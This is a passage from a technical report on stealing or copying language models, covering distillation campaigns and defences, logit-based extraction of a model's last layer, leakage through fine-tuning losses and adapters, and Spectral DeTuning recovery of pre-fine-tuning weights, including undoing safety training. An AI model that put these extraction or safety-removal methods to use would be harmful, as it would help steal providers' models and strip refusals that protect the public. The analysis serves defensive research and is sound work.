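Random guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, so the inherited weights didn't help there until the model could also learn from the teacher's logits. But on HellaSwag, nearly all the gain came from the weights. The table has no model that started from random weights and learned from the logits, so it doesn't show how much an emulator adds for a thief who can query the full model anyway.

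The last row suggests that a larger emulator is a better starting point. Halving the 8B model, which had itself been pruned from the 15B model and retrained, worked better than removing nearly three-quarters of the 15B model in one step.

That 8B model, called Minitron 8B, is the best-known result from this research. It scored 63.8% on MMLU after retraining on 94 billion tokens, while the original 15B model scored 66.6%. Nemotron-3 8B, which NVIDIA trained from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens, scored 54.7%. The 40-fold difference in tokens doesn't isolate the effect of inherited weights, because Nemotron-3 belonged to an older generation and Minitron also had a teacher. *Minitron-SSM* (2025) describes a later use of the same approach to make a 4-billion-weight version of Nemotron-H 8B, with the larger model as the teacher.

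A thief would have a harder time than these researchers, who held all of the teacher's weights and could choose which parts to keep. A customer has to use the emulator provided. The researchers also had the teacher's logits for the whole vocabulary and the data its makers had prepared for training it. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend also matching the teacher's internal activations when the smaller model has lost many layers, but an emulator customer never sees the missing layers' activations. Every model in these experiments stayed smaller than the original, so the results show that a shortened model can recover much of its ability, but do not show that adding new layers would restore the rest.

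### What the head start is worth in money

With its inherited layers, the shortened Llama model reached 64.4% accuracy after training on 50 billion tokens. Starting from random weights, it reached 60.7% after 50 billion tokens and 66.2% after 250 billion. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, a random start would need about 150 billion tokens to reach 64.4%, roughly three times as many as with the inherited layers.

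By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. The shortened model has 4.5 billion weights, so the cheaper run takes

6 × (4.5 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁹) = 1.35 × 10²¹ operations.

Suppose a rented graphics processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $3 an hour. The run then takes about 940 processor-hours and costs about $2,800. Starting from random weights would cost about $8,400, so the head start saves roughly $5,600. If it also saved 100 billion tokens for a model with 70 billion weights, it would be worth about $87,500.

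These figures leave out salaries, failed runs and the cost of preparing data. They also assume that the thief trains on plain text. If the thief wanted the provider's outputs for every token and paid $1 per million tokens, the queries would cost $50,000 with the inherited layers and $150,000 without them. The emulator would save about $100,000 in fees, far more than it saves in computing, if it reduced the number of tokens by the same factor as in plain-text training.

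### Starting from a public model

As with the image classifiers, random weights are a weak baseline, and a public model is a more realistic alternative. Before any tuning, Xiao and colleagues' emulator of OPT-6.7B averaged 28.5% on the eight question-answering tests, while OPT-1.3B, a much smaller public model, averaged 42.5%. Even after tuning, the emulator scored below the untuned OPT-1.3B, though Zhang and colleagues' better-designed copy scored above it.

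A public model can also learn a specific skill from relatively few of the provider's answers. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small public models on a teacher model's worked solutions to about 8,000 mathematics questions. They then used reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt each problem many times and makes its successful attempts more likely. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 24.3% on three mathematics tests after reinforcement learning alone, 19.8% after distillation alone, and 30.5% after both. Even at 1,000 tokens per solution, the distillation would have needed only 8 million tokens from the teacher, compared with the 50 billion in the cost estimate.

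A public model is therefore probably the better start for someone who wants a model that is good at mathematics or programming. An emulator has advantages for a thief who wants high fidelity, because it contains layers of the secret model. It could also be the better start if the secret model was far ahead of every public one, or if the provider had distilled the emulator carefully. The distilled emulator of GPT2-XL had fewer than half as many layers as the full model but averaged 37.7% before tuning, not far below the full model's 41.9%. Researchers could compare the two starts by giving an emulator and a public model of the same size the same queries and the same amount of training.

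### Hiding the reasoning

A provider can't stop a customer from training an emulator on public text, but it can limit what the customer learns from the finished model. It can withhold logits, hide the model's reasoning, alter its answers or restrict accounts.

Providers have reason to take copying seriously. Anthropic and Google reported distillation campaigns against their models in 2026. In September, three US agencies, including the FBI, published an advisory accusing China-based AI companies of running such campaigns on an industrial scale. Javaheri and colleagues cite these reports as evidence that existing defences are probably ineffective, though they note that the attackers' training methods remain unknown. The reported campaigns collected the models' answers and reasoning through ordinary account access, which an emulator customer would also need.

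Many models write long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show users only a summary of it, partly to make copying harder. Javaheri and colleagues tested this defence on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They had a weak public model expand each summary and answer into a full solution, then trained Llama-3.2-3B on those solutions. For Claude and GPT, they could compare this with training on the actual hidden reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the models trained on the expanded solutions and those trained on the hidden reasoning performed about equally well on the two harder mathematics tests.

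The useful information must have come from the summaries, because solutions that the weak model wrote without them didn't help on the harder tests. On easier school problems, training on the expanded summaries from GPT and Gemini sometimes made the student (the model being trained) slightly worse. The experiments used small students and a narrow range of subjects, so they don't show how well summaries would protect a leading model from a well-funded competitor.

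### Altering the answers

Antidistillation sampling makes the teacher output words that are likely to harm the performance of a student trained on them. Javaheri and colleagues tested the method on two students, before and after reinforcement learning. The teacher itself lost about 10% of its accuracy at the low setting, 30% at the medium setting and 86% at the high setting. The table gives the students' average scores on the three mathematics tests.

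| Teacher's answers | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before | Qwen2.5-0.5B, after | Llama-3.2-3B, before | Llama-3.2-3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Unaltered | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Low setting | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Medium setting | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| High setting | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

For the Qwen student, reinforcement learning removed the effect of the defence's low and medium settings. But this student scored 40.3% without any teacher and 40.6% with unaltered answers, so there was almost no gain for the defence to prevent. The Llama student gained 3.6 points from unaltered answers, and altered answers left it worse off than no answers, even after reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that this student may have had a worse teacher. The stronger objection to the defence is that few providers would give up a tenth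 of their model's accuracy for every customer.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence, LADS, that doesn't make any customer's answers worse. A language model uses random numbers to choose among likely next tokens, so it usually answers the same question differently each time. LADS sorts questions by meaning and counts how many of each kind an account has asked. If two accounts each ask their third question about similar triangles, the model uses the same random numbers for both and tends to give similar answers, so a thief with 50 accounts collects many near-duplicates. An honest customer with one account notices nothing, because an account never gets the same random numbers twice.

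In the simplest version, all 50 accounts receive the same set of answers, so the thief learns no more than it would from one account. The theoretical limit on the student's error on new examples then shrinks with the square root of the number of queries per account rather than of the total, which makes the limit about seven times as large.

The effect was smaller in practice. Diao and colleagues trained three public models on answers from the large Qwen3.5-397B, and assumed that LADS would match similar questions correctly 70% of the time. Ordinary answers raised Llama-3.1-8B from 43.6% to 73.4% on GSM8K, while answers protected by LADS raised it to 62.7%. Across five combinations of model and test, protected answers produced between 56% and 81% of the gain from ordinary answers.

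Those experiments may overstate how well the defence works, because the thief asked ten rephrasings of every question and would have got fewer duplicates by asking ten different questions. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that LADS becomes less effective when a thief's questions cover many subjects, and someone rebuilding a general model from an emulator would need to ask such a wide range of questions. LADS also affects only which tokens the model picks. If the service returned probabilities as well, the thief could learn from all the likely tokens instead of just the chosen one. Diao and colleagues did not train their students further with reinforcement learning, which might narrow the gap.

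### Restricting accounts and topics

Javaheri and colleagues put more hope in defences that look for patterns across many queries, since a single request for a proof looks the same whether it comes from a mathematician or from someone trying to copy the model. They believe providers currently detect most campaigns only afterwards. Attackers spread their queries over many accounts in different places, and Diao and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of multi-account campaigns aimed at reasoning, tool use and coding. Refusing whole topics can also work where the risk justifies it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declines cybersecurity questions, which reportedly stopped a competitor's attempt to copy its skills in that field.

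A provider that lends emulators may be able to control accounts more easily than a public service can, because it deals with each customer individually and plugs in that customer's layers. If it limited each customer to 10 million tokens a day, collecting outputs for 50 billion tokens would take one customer almost 14 years. But the same limit would let a customer collect 8,000 worked solutions of 1,000 tokens each in less than a day, so it would not slow down a thief who trained the emulator mostly on public text and used queries only for the skills still missing.

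## What a hosted fine-tuning service's losses and probabilities reveal

A hosted fine-tuning service sends the customer only a name for calling the tuned model and some training statistics, not activations, gradients or layers. The statistics include losses, which providers calculate from the model's probabilities. Carlini and colleagues used such probabilities to recover the last matrix of ada and babbage, and providers then restricted what they return with ordinary answers.

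### What the services return

OpenAI's *Jobs*, the reference page for its fine-tuning interface, lists two kinds of result, the loss and the token accuracy (the share of tokens the model predicts correctly). The service reports both for the training examples and for any validation examples the customer sets aside to check progress. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* adds that the service keeps a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, from each of the last three passes through the data. Customers can send prompts to a checkpoint, but the guide doesn't offer it as a file.

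Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes similar statistics, including the loss, token accuracy and number of predicted tokens at each training step. Its list of statistics still names only Gemini 2.0 Flash, although the page's example tunes Gemini 3.5 Flash. Microsoft also sells fine-tuning of OpenAI models, and its *Create a fine-tuning job* describes a results file with periodic validation statistics.

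| November 2026 | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a job | Active existing customers, until January 6, 2027 | Any customer |
| Loss and token accuracy | For training and validation examples | For training and validation examples |
| Log-probabilities of single tokens | Not among the training results | Not among the training results |
| Checkpoints | Last three passes, by name only | By name only |
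| Download of weights | Not offered | Not offered |
| Batch size | Customer can set it | Not among the listed settings |

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. A tuned model stops working when its base model is retired, so the tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working on January 14, 2027.

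Google's interface for individual developers has had no tunable model since May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*. Google Cloud, the company's business platform, added a preview of reinforcement fine-tuning to its web console in September 2026 and says it shows training statistics in real time. On November 20, Google Cloud made ordinary fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

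### How logits give away the last layer

Carlini and colleagues exploited a mismatch in size. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens produces 100,000 logits at every position, but it calculates all of them from a vector of only a few thousand numbers:

z = Wx.

Here x is the vector that enters the last layer, and h is the model's width, the number of entries in x. The matrix W has one row of h numbers for each token, and z contains the logits.

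Take a toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and suppose the attacker sends three prompts:

| Prompt | Hidden vector x | Logits z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4, −2) |
| 3 | (0, 5) | (0, 5, 5, −5) |

The attacker sees only the logits. The third set is twice the second minus the first, so it adds nothing new, and neither would the logits from any further prompt. If the attacker stacks the logit vectors as the columns of a matrix Q, the rank of Q (the largest number of columns of which none is a linear combination of the others) stays at two. In general, the rank stops growing at h, the width of the model, so the attacker can learn the width from it.

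The first two columns of Q also give a version of W. They form a matrix with rows (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 4) and (1, −2). This matrix equals WG, where the unknown matrix G has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). Multiplying WG by (−1, 2) gives the third set of logits.

If the logits were exact, the attacker could count the independent columns of Q. Real logits contain rounding errors, which make every new column look slightly independent, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition. This splits Q into a sum of simple patterns and gives the size of each, called its singular value. The three toy prompts have singular values of 10.4, 3.5 and 0. If one logit were off by 0.01, the third singular value would be at most 0.01, and the drop after the second would still be obvious. The decomposition, Q = UΣVᵀ, also yields the last layer, because the columns of UΣ that belong to the large singular values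 equal W times some unknown h × h matrix.

Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models, whose weights they could check. For five of them, the estimated width was exactly right or off by one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has vectors of 768 numbers but an estimated width of 757. They found that the model does use only 757 dimensions.

### What it cost on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned all the logits. OpenAI returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. An attacker could add a large bias to lift an unlikely token into the top five, read its log-probability, and then subtract the bias. One of the five places went to a fixed reference token, which the attacker used to cancel the constant that separates log-probabilities from logits, so each query revealed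 four logits.

| Model | Width | Cost of the width | Error in the last matrix | Cost of the last matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | 0.0005 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | 0.0007 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Not extracted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Undisclosed | $200 | Not extracted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Undisclosed | $800 | Not extracted | $8,000 (estimate) |

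OpenAI approved the tests in advance and confirmed that all five widths were correct. The errors are root-mean-square differences from the true weights, measured after choosing the best G. Random weights would have given an error of about 0.02 on the open models. Finding the width cost less than extracting the matrix because it requires logits for only slightly more than h tokens, rather than the whole vocabulary.

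The last layer is a small part of a model, with about 2% of the weights in LLaMA-7B (131 million, from a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 4,096). Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers below it, because those layers are non-linear. Their attack does let someone calculate the vector that enters the last layer for any prompt, up to the unknown G. A customer in a three-part split receives similar vectors from the trunk, but also has gradients and the trunk's inputs.

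They also suggest a way to find G. Providers often store each weight in only four or eight bits, which limits the values it can take, and very few choices of G would turn the stolen matrix into one containing only those values. Finding the right choice is very hard in general, though particular cases might be easier.

### Restricting logits

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them of the attack. Removing the logit bias would stop it, but some customers use the bias to control a model's output. A provider could instead let customers list forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of that control and still block the attack.

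A milder option is to refuse requests that use a bias and ask for log-probabilities at the same time. The attack still works, but it takes more queries. Without log-probabilities, an attacker can keep adjusting the bias until the service returns a different token. The most efficient version of this took 3.7 queries per logit and recovered the logits to 18 bits of precision, compared with 0.25 queries and 23 bits for the original method. Even a service that returned one log-probability and allowed only a bias of 0 or −1 would leak one logit per query, though to only six bits of precision.

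To mislead attackers, Carlini and colleagues also added small extra dimensions of random noise to the last layer of GPT-2 Small. This made the model's width appear to be 1,024 without materially affecting its predictions. The defense hides the width, which is much less important to keep secret than the model's capabilities.

### A training loss is an average log-probability

OpenAI had already closed a related leak in 2023. Until then, a customer could send a text and get back the log-probability of each token in it. A training loss is an average of these same numbers with the sign reversed:

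L = −(1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | earlier tokens),

where t₁ to t_N are the tokens the model is supposed to learn. Suppose an example's answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.61 and 4.61, which average 2.30. A customer who sees a loss of 2.30 learns that the three probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.1, but not which token was the unlikely one.

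A service's training loss can therefore reveal information that the service leaves out of ordinary answers. The loss even covers tokens that would be missing from a list of the most likely ones, because the customer chooses the training text. The formula is the textbook one, but a service may weight tokens differently or count hidden formatting tokens. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) found experimentally that the loss Google reported for Gemini was a noisy approximation of the model's log-probabilities.

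In April 2025 Google restricted the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, and required batches of at least four examples. It told Labunets and colleagues that these changes stopped customers from matching reported losses to individual examples. OpenAI's interface still lets customers set the batch size, and its guide shows a sample job with one example per batch. Limits like Google's make it harder for honest customers to tell whether their training is working, because they use the same settings and statistics to check.

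### Could losses reveal the last layer?

The arithmetic suggests that an attacker could in principle recover the last layer from losses, but that this would be a very poor way to get it. This is an inference, not a demonstrated attack.

In the toy model, the four possible next tokens after the first prompt would have losses of 1.49, 2.49, 0.49 and 2.49. Subtracting the first loss from the others gives 1, −1 and 1, which are the corresponding logit differences with their signs reversed. Enough exact losses would therefore give the same information as log-probabilities.

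The first obstacle is the number of losses required. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, finding the width would take values for about 4,097 tokens on each of 4,097 prompts, or 16.8 million in all. Recovering the whole last layer would take about 410 million. A service reports one training loss per step, however many examples the step includes. Google Cloud allowed up to 10 million text examples in a Gemini 2.5 Flash job. In batches of four, one pass through them would produce 2.5 million losses, so a customer would need seven jobs of the maximum size to find the width and 164 to recover the layer. These are minimum counts because they assume that an average over four examples is as useful as a single value.

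A bigger problem is that the provider updates the model's weights after every step, so each loss comes from a slightly different model, whereas the calculation needs thousands of values from the same one. How much this matters depends on the learning rate. In the strictest case, only the first loss of each job would describe the original model, and the customer would need 16.8 million jobs just to find the model's width. OpenAI's sample job took about 15 minutes, so running that many one after another would take almost 490 years.

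Validation losses avoid some of this because the service calculates them without updating the weights, but they are averages over many examples. OpenAI can calculate the loss over the customer's whole validation set instead of a sampled batch, which is more informative for an honest customer but still gives only one number.

Rounding the losses would also make the attack harder. The sample checkpoint in OpenAI's guide has a validation loss of 0.134, which is given to three decimal places. If a service gave all its losses this way, a loss of about 10 would carry roughly 13 bits of information, compared with the 23 bits of precision Carlini and colleagues had for each logit. Rounding errors this large might hide the drop in the singular values.

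Price is a smaller obstacle than the others. If each example has 20 tokens, each batch has four examples, and training costs $5 per million tokens (round numbers, not any provider's prices), finding the width would cost about $6,700. Recovering the whole last layer, and nothing beyond it, would cost about $164,000. Both figures assume that the weights stay fixed. Carlini and colleagues' estimates for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 were $800 for the width and $8,000 for the layer, so the layer would cost about 20 times as much here.

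### What fine-tuning adds to ordinary queries

Losses add the most information when a service's ordinary answers contain only text. The customer can still estimate a token's probability by sending the same prompt many times, but measuring a probability of 0.01 to within about 0.001 takes around 10,000 answers, and a one-in-a-million token would hardly ever appear. A loss directly reflects the probability of even such a rare token. Losses add much less when the service already returns log-probabilities. According to Labunets and colleagues, OpenAI returned log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens in 2025, while some other providers returned none.

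Access to a tuned model reveals little more about the last layer. If the provider trains only adapters in the lower layers, the tuned model has the same W as the original. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could still find out whether W has changed, which would reveal something about how the provider fine-tunes. A LoRA adapter of rank r on the last layer would leave at least h − r of the h dimensions unchanged, so comparing the two models could also reveal something about r. On Google's platform, customers already know r because they choose the adapter size.

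Fine-tuning can reveal information about the deeper layers that queries alone can't. Suppose two tiny networks compute f(x) = a·b·x, one with a = 1 and b = 6, the other with a = 2 and b = 3. Both output 6x, so no query can distinguish them. Each is then trained for one step of size 0.01 on an example with input 1 and target 5, using half the squared error as the loss. The first network's weights become 0.94 and 5.99, and its output for x = 1 falls from 6 to 5.63. The second network's weights become 1.97 and 2.98, and its output falls only to 5.87, so the customer can now distinguish the two networks with a single query.

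In theory, a fine-tuning customer could therefore rule out some rescaled versions of a model that would look the same to anyone who only sends prompts. Versions that differ only in the order of their neurons would still be indistinguishable, because they also respond to training in the same way.

This fact about gradient descent is far from a method for stealing a language model. The customer could collect plenty of numbers by paying to run more prompts through the tuned model. But those numbers depend on billions of hidden weights through the same kind of non-linear equations that a customer who can see activations cannot solve. The customer would also need training details that a service may not disclose, such as the adapter's random starting values and the exact rule for updating weights.

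Fine-tuning may even make a model less useful to copy. Google Cloud warns that ordinary fine-tuning examples teach a model that normally reasons before answering to skip the reasoning, and recommends turning reasoning off or to its minimum for tuned tasks. Someone who wants to distil the model's reasoning would probably do better to prompt the untuned version, which doesn't require a fine-tuning service.

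## What downloaded adapters and merged models reveal

OpenAI and Google Cloud keep tuned models on their own machines, but another provider could let customers download them. It might release only the LoRA adapter (B and A), which doesn't work without the hidden matrix W, or a merged model, in which W is replaced by W + BA and which works on its own. A customer who can download neither can still query the tuned model.

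### One step of adapter training

A layer with an adapter computes y = Wx + BAx, leaving out a fixed scaling factor. If g is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output, the gradients for the two trained matrices are

∂L/∂B = g(Ax)ᵀ and ∂L/∂A = Bᵀg xᵀ.

*PiSSA* (Meng, Wang and Zhang, 2024) gives the same formulas with A and B swapped. Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapter has no effect at first. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation page, this is the default in PEFT, a popular software library for training adapters.

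While B is zero, the gradient for A is also zero, so the first step changes only B. With a learning rate of η, plain gradient descent gives

B = −η g(Ax)ᵀ.

W is not in this formula, but it affects g because the loss depends on the layer's output. With the earlier hidden matrix, whose rows are (2, 1) and (−1, 3), and a rank-1 adapter with A = (1, 2), the input (1, 1) gives Ax = 3 and an output of (3, 2). If the target is (1, 3) and the loss is half the squared error, then g = (2, −1). A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes B to (−0.6, 0.3).

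A customer who knows the input, the target and the learning rate can calculate g from B, and then the output (3, 2) from g. But this reveals only one input-output pair, which the customer could also have got from a single query to this one-layer model. A hidden matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, 1) also turns (1, 1) into (3, 2), so it would have produced the same adapter.

In a language model, the customer usually knows neither x nor g for a hidden layer, and both depend on the weights of other layers. After the first step, A changes too, by multiples of x. The finished adapter therefore mixes the layer's inputs and output gradients, added up over many examples. Most training also uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each number's step separately. Adam's first step changes every number by almost the same amount, so it preserves little more than the sign of each gradient.

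A customer in a three-part split never sees the activations and gradients inside the trunk, but adapters on the middle layers retain some information about them.

### No published recovery from adapters alone

A single ordinary adapter is too small to contain W. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 numbers, while W has 16.8 million. A customer could collect as many numbers as W has by training 128 adapters on different data, but would then have to solve the same kind of non-linear equations as a customer who records activations.

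As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a recovery of base weights from adapters alone. Researchers have instead extracted information about the fine-tuning data. *W2T* (2026) shows that a trained decoder can infer attributes of the training data from LoRA weights and predict how well an adapter will perform. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026), a simple classifier identified the subject area of the training data. It worked better with the tuned model's activations or generated text than with statistics about the weight changes.

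An adapter can store a substantial amount of information about the customer's training examples. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters to memorise random token sequences and found that they stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter on a small test model. At 3.4 bits per parameter, the rank-16 adapter in the example could hold about 56 kilobytes. None of this information is about W, so the customer learns nothing new about the provider's model from it. But if the customer shares the adapter, other people might learn about the customer's data.

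### Adapters that start from the hidden weights

Some training methods put part of W into the adapter before training begins. The best known is PiSSA, which Meng and colleagues designed to make fine-tuning faster and more accurate. It applies singular value decomposition to W, puts the r largest patterns into the adapter, and freezes the rest:

W = USVᵀ, B = UᵣSᵣ^½, A = Sᵣ^½Vᵣᵀ, W_res = W − BA.

Here S contains the singular values, and the subscript r means that only the r largest and their patterns are kept. For example, let W have rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Its singular values are 4 and 2, and it splits into

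(3, 1; 1, 3) = (2, 2; 2, 2) + (1, −1; −1, 1),

where a semicolon separates the rows. A rank-1 PiSSA adapter starts as the first matrix on the right, which is the best rank-1 approximation of W. Anyone who downloads the adapter after a short training run gets a slightly altered copy of that approximation.

The form that Meng and colleagues recommend for sharing adapters would reveal this part of W exactly. A trained PiSSA adapter B′A′ fits only the frozen remainder W_res, which is inconvenient for users who have the ordinary W. Meng and colleagues therefore convert the adapter into the change from the original weights, B′A′ − BA, and store it as the product of two matrices that are twice as thick:

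ΔW = [B′ B] [A′; −A].

The second half of each matrix is a starting matrix, apart from a minus sign, so multiplying these two halves gives the leading part of W. This is harmless for the open models in the experiments, since anyone can download their weights. A provider with a secret model could multiply out ΔW and factor it again before release, so that BA would no longer be stored separately. It would be better still to use the ordinary random start.

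A provider might nevertheless want PiSSA for its better results. After training on mathematics problems, LLaMA 2-7B scored 53.07% on GSM8K with PiSSA and 42.30% with ordinary LoRA. The adapter had 320 million parameters and the whole model had 6.7 billion, so the adapter could disclose only a small part of the weights. A higher rank would disclose more, and at full rank the starting adapter would equal W. If a service used PiSSA and let customers choose the rank, they could therefore choose how much of W to receive.

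PEFT offers several other ways to initialize an adapter that would reveal something about a hidden model. OLoRA also derives the starting adapter from W. MiCA sets B to the singular vectors of W with the smallest singular values and keeps it frozen, so the finished adapter contains those vectors exactly, though they contribute least to W. EVA uses the layer's activations, and LoRA-GA uses gradients. These leaks follow from the formulas, and nobody appears to have tested how much they would help someone rebuild a model.

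### Merged weights

A customer who downloads merged weights has the exact weights of a complete, working model. The provider can then keep secret only the model as it was before fine-tuning.

If the customer also has the adapter, it can recover the earlier model by subtraction. In the one-step example, BA has rows (−0.6, −1.2) and (0.3, 0.6), so the merged matrix has rows (1.4, −0.2) and (−0.7, 3.6). Subtracting BA gives back the rows (2, 1) and (−1, 3). Without the adapter, the customer can't recover the earlier matrix from one merged matrix, because it can't tell which low-rank matrix the provider added.

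*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that several merged models with the same base can be enough to recover the base's weights. Horwitz and colleagues were concerned about developers who train a model, fine-tune it to refuse dangerous requests, and release only the safer version, because someone who recovered the earlier weights would undo the safety training. At the time, they knew of no major model that had been released in several versions with LoRA safety training, so this was a warning about future releases.

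### Spectral DeTuning

The method, Spectral DeTuning, treats each layer separately. Suppose the attacker has n merged matrices W′₁, …, W′ₙ, each equal to the same hidden W plus a different change Mᵢ of rank at most r. The attacker looks for the W and the changes that minimise

Σ ‖W′ᵢ − (W + Mᵢ)‖².

Finding everything at once is hard, but each half of the problem has an exact solution when the other half is fixed. The attacker starts with the average of the merged matrices as an estimate W*, and then repeats two updates:

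1. Calculate the decomposition W′ᵢ − W* = UᵢΣᵢVᵢᵀ for each model, and set Mᵢ = UᵢΣᵢ,ᵣVᵢᵀ, where Σᵢ,ᵣ keeps only the r largest singular values.
2. Set W* = (1/n) Σ (W′ᵢ − Mᵢ).

For example, let W be a 3 × 3 matrix with 1, 2 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Three customers' adapters each add 6 to a different diagonal entry, a rank-1 change. The merged matrices have the diagonals (7, 2, 3), (1, 8, 3) and (1, 2, 9), and their average has the diagonal (3, 4, 5).

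The first model differs from the average by (4, −2, −2). The best rank-1 approximation keeps only the largest entry, so the attacker estimates the change as (4, 0, 0) and subtracts it, leaving (3, 2, 3). The same step on the other two models gives (1, 4, 3) and (1, 2, 5). The new average is (1.67, 2.67, 3.67), which is closer to the hidden (1, 2, 3). The next round gives (1.22, 2.22, 3.22). The error shrinks to a third in every round, reaching about 0.00003 after ten rounds.

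Two models would not be enough here. The diagonals (7, 2, 3) and (1, 8, 3) could come from the true W, but also from (7, 8, 3) if each adapter had subtracted 6 from one entry. The third model rules this out, because it would then differ from W in all three entries. (In this example one could also find W by taking the most common value of each entry. A real adapter usually changes every entry of the matrix, so that shortcut would fail.)

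The attacker also needs to know the rank of the changes. Horwitz and colleagues estimate it by subtracting the merged matrices from one another in pairs. W cancels, and the rank of the difference can't exceed the sum of the two adapters' ranks. This gave the correct ranks in all the hundreds of combinations they tested. Starting with a low rank and raising it whenever progress stalled made weight recovery faster and more accurate.

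### How closely it recovered three models

Horwitz and colleagues tested a vision transformer (ViT), the image generator Stable Diffusion and the language model Mistral-7B. The original models were public, so the researchers could check their results. For Mistral, they tested models after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and after further training to prefer better answers (DPO).

The table gives the squared error per weight as a power of ten, averaged over the layers. A score of −16 means that each weight is typically off by about 0.00000001.

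| Model | Merged versions used | One tuned version | Average of the versions | Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, SFT | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

The recovered models also behaved much like the originals. On a measure of visual difference between generated images, the recovered Stable Diffusion scored 0.009, while a simple average of the tuned versions scored 0.482. The researchers downloaded the Stable Diffusion adapters from a public website instead of training their own. Recovering Mistral took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards, and the method did not require training data or running the model.

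Higher LoRA ranks made recovery harder. In two series of ViT tests, the score worsened from about −15.6 at rank 8 to −4.8 at rank 32 in one, and from −15.8 to −9.6 in the other. A score of −4.8 is hardly better than that of a tuned model before any attack. Horwitz and colleagues did not attack models whose weights had all been fine-tuned without LoRA, which they expect to be the hardest case.

They know of no defence for models that are already public, but a provider that has released only one merged version could avoid releasing more. A service that sold merged downloads would have less control over how many versions got out, because one customer could pay for a dozen small fine-tuning jobs. But its customers would already have full working models, so recovery of the untuned version matters mainly if the provider has a particular reason to hide it.

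### Copying an adapter through queries

*StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack in which the base model is public and the adapter is secret. The attacker sends queries to the tuned model and trains a new adapter to imitate its answers.

Wang and colleagues attacked image classifiers, each made from a public vision transformer and a rank-4 adapter. The attacker knew the class names but had none of the training images. It used a language model to describe pictures of each class and an image generator to draw them. In one version of the attack, StolenLoRA-Rand, it queried the victim with these pictures. In the other, StolenLoRA-DSL, it queried the victim only with pictures for which its replica's prediction was uncertain or differed from the intended class, and used the intended class as the label for the rest.

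The table gives accuracy in per cent after 10,000 queries. "Different base" means the attacker's public model had the same general architecture as the victim's but was trained differently.

| Task | Victim | Same base, Rand | Same base, DSL | Different base, Rand | Different base, DSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 88.09 | 75.35 | 73.23 | 45.70 | 50.14 |
| Objects | 94.47 | 87.62 | 89.30 | 51.75 | 65.01 |
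| Indoor scenes | 85.52 | 82.38 | 82.61 | 59.18 | 65.07 |
| Food | 91.07 | 79.00 | 80.57 | 43.16 | 44.53 |
| Flowers | 98.66 | 93.74 | 87.46 | 59.29 | 61.16 |

Wang and colleagues define the success rate as the replica's accuracy divided by the victim's. Their highest rate, 96.60%, is for indoor scenes where the replica and victim share the same base (82.61/85.52). The abstract says the attack reached this rate "even in cross-backbone scenarios", but the best result with a different base was 76.09%.

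The success rate also includes abilities that the attacker didn't steal. A fairer measure of theft would subtract the accuracy of a replica trained without any queries, using generated pictures labelled with the class the attacker asked for.

Withholding probabilities was only a partial defence. When the victim returned only the name of the predicted class, the Rand replica for birds fell from 75.35% to 67.00% with the same base. With a different base, some replicas improved.

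Wang and colleagues propose a defence in which the owner trains two adapters, L_A and L_B, and answers each query with one of them at random. The training loss is

L(L_A) + L(L_B) − λ·KL(L_A‖L_B),

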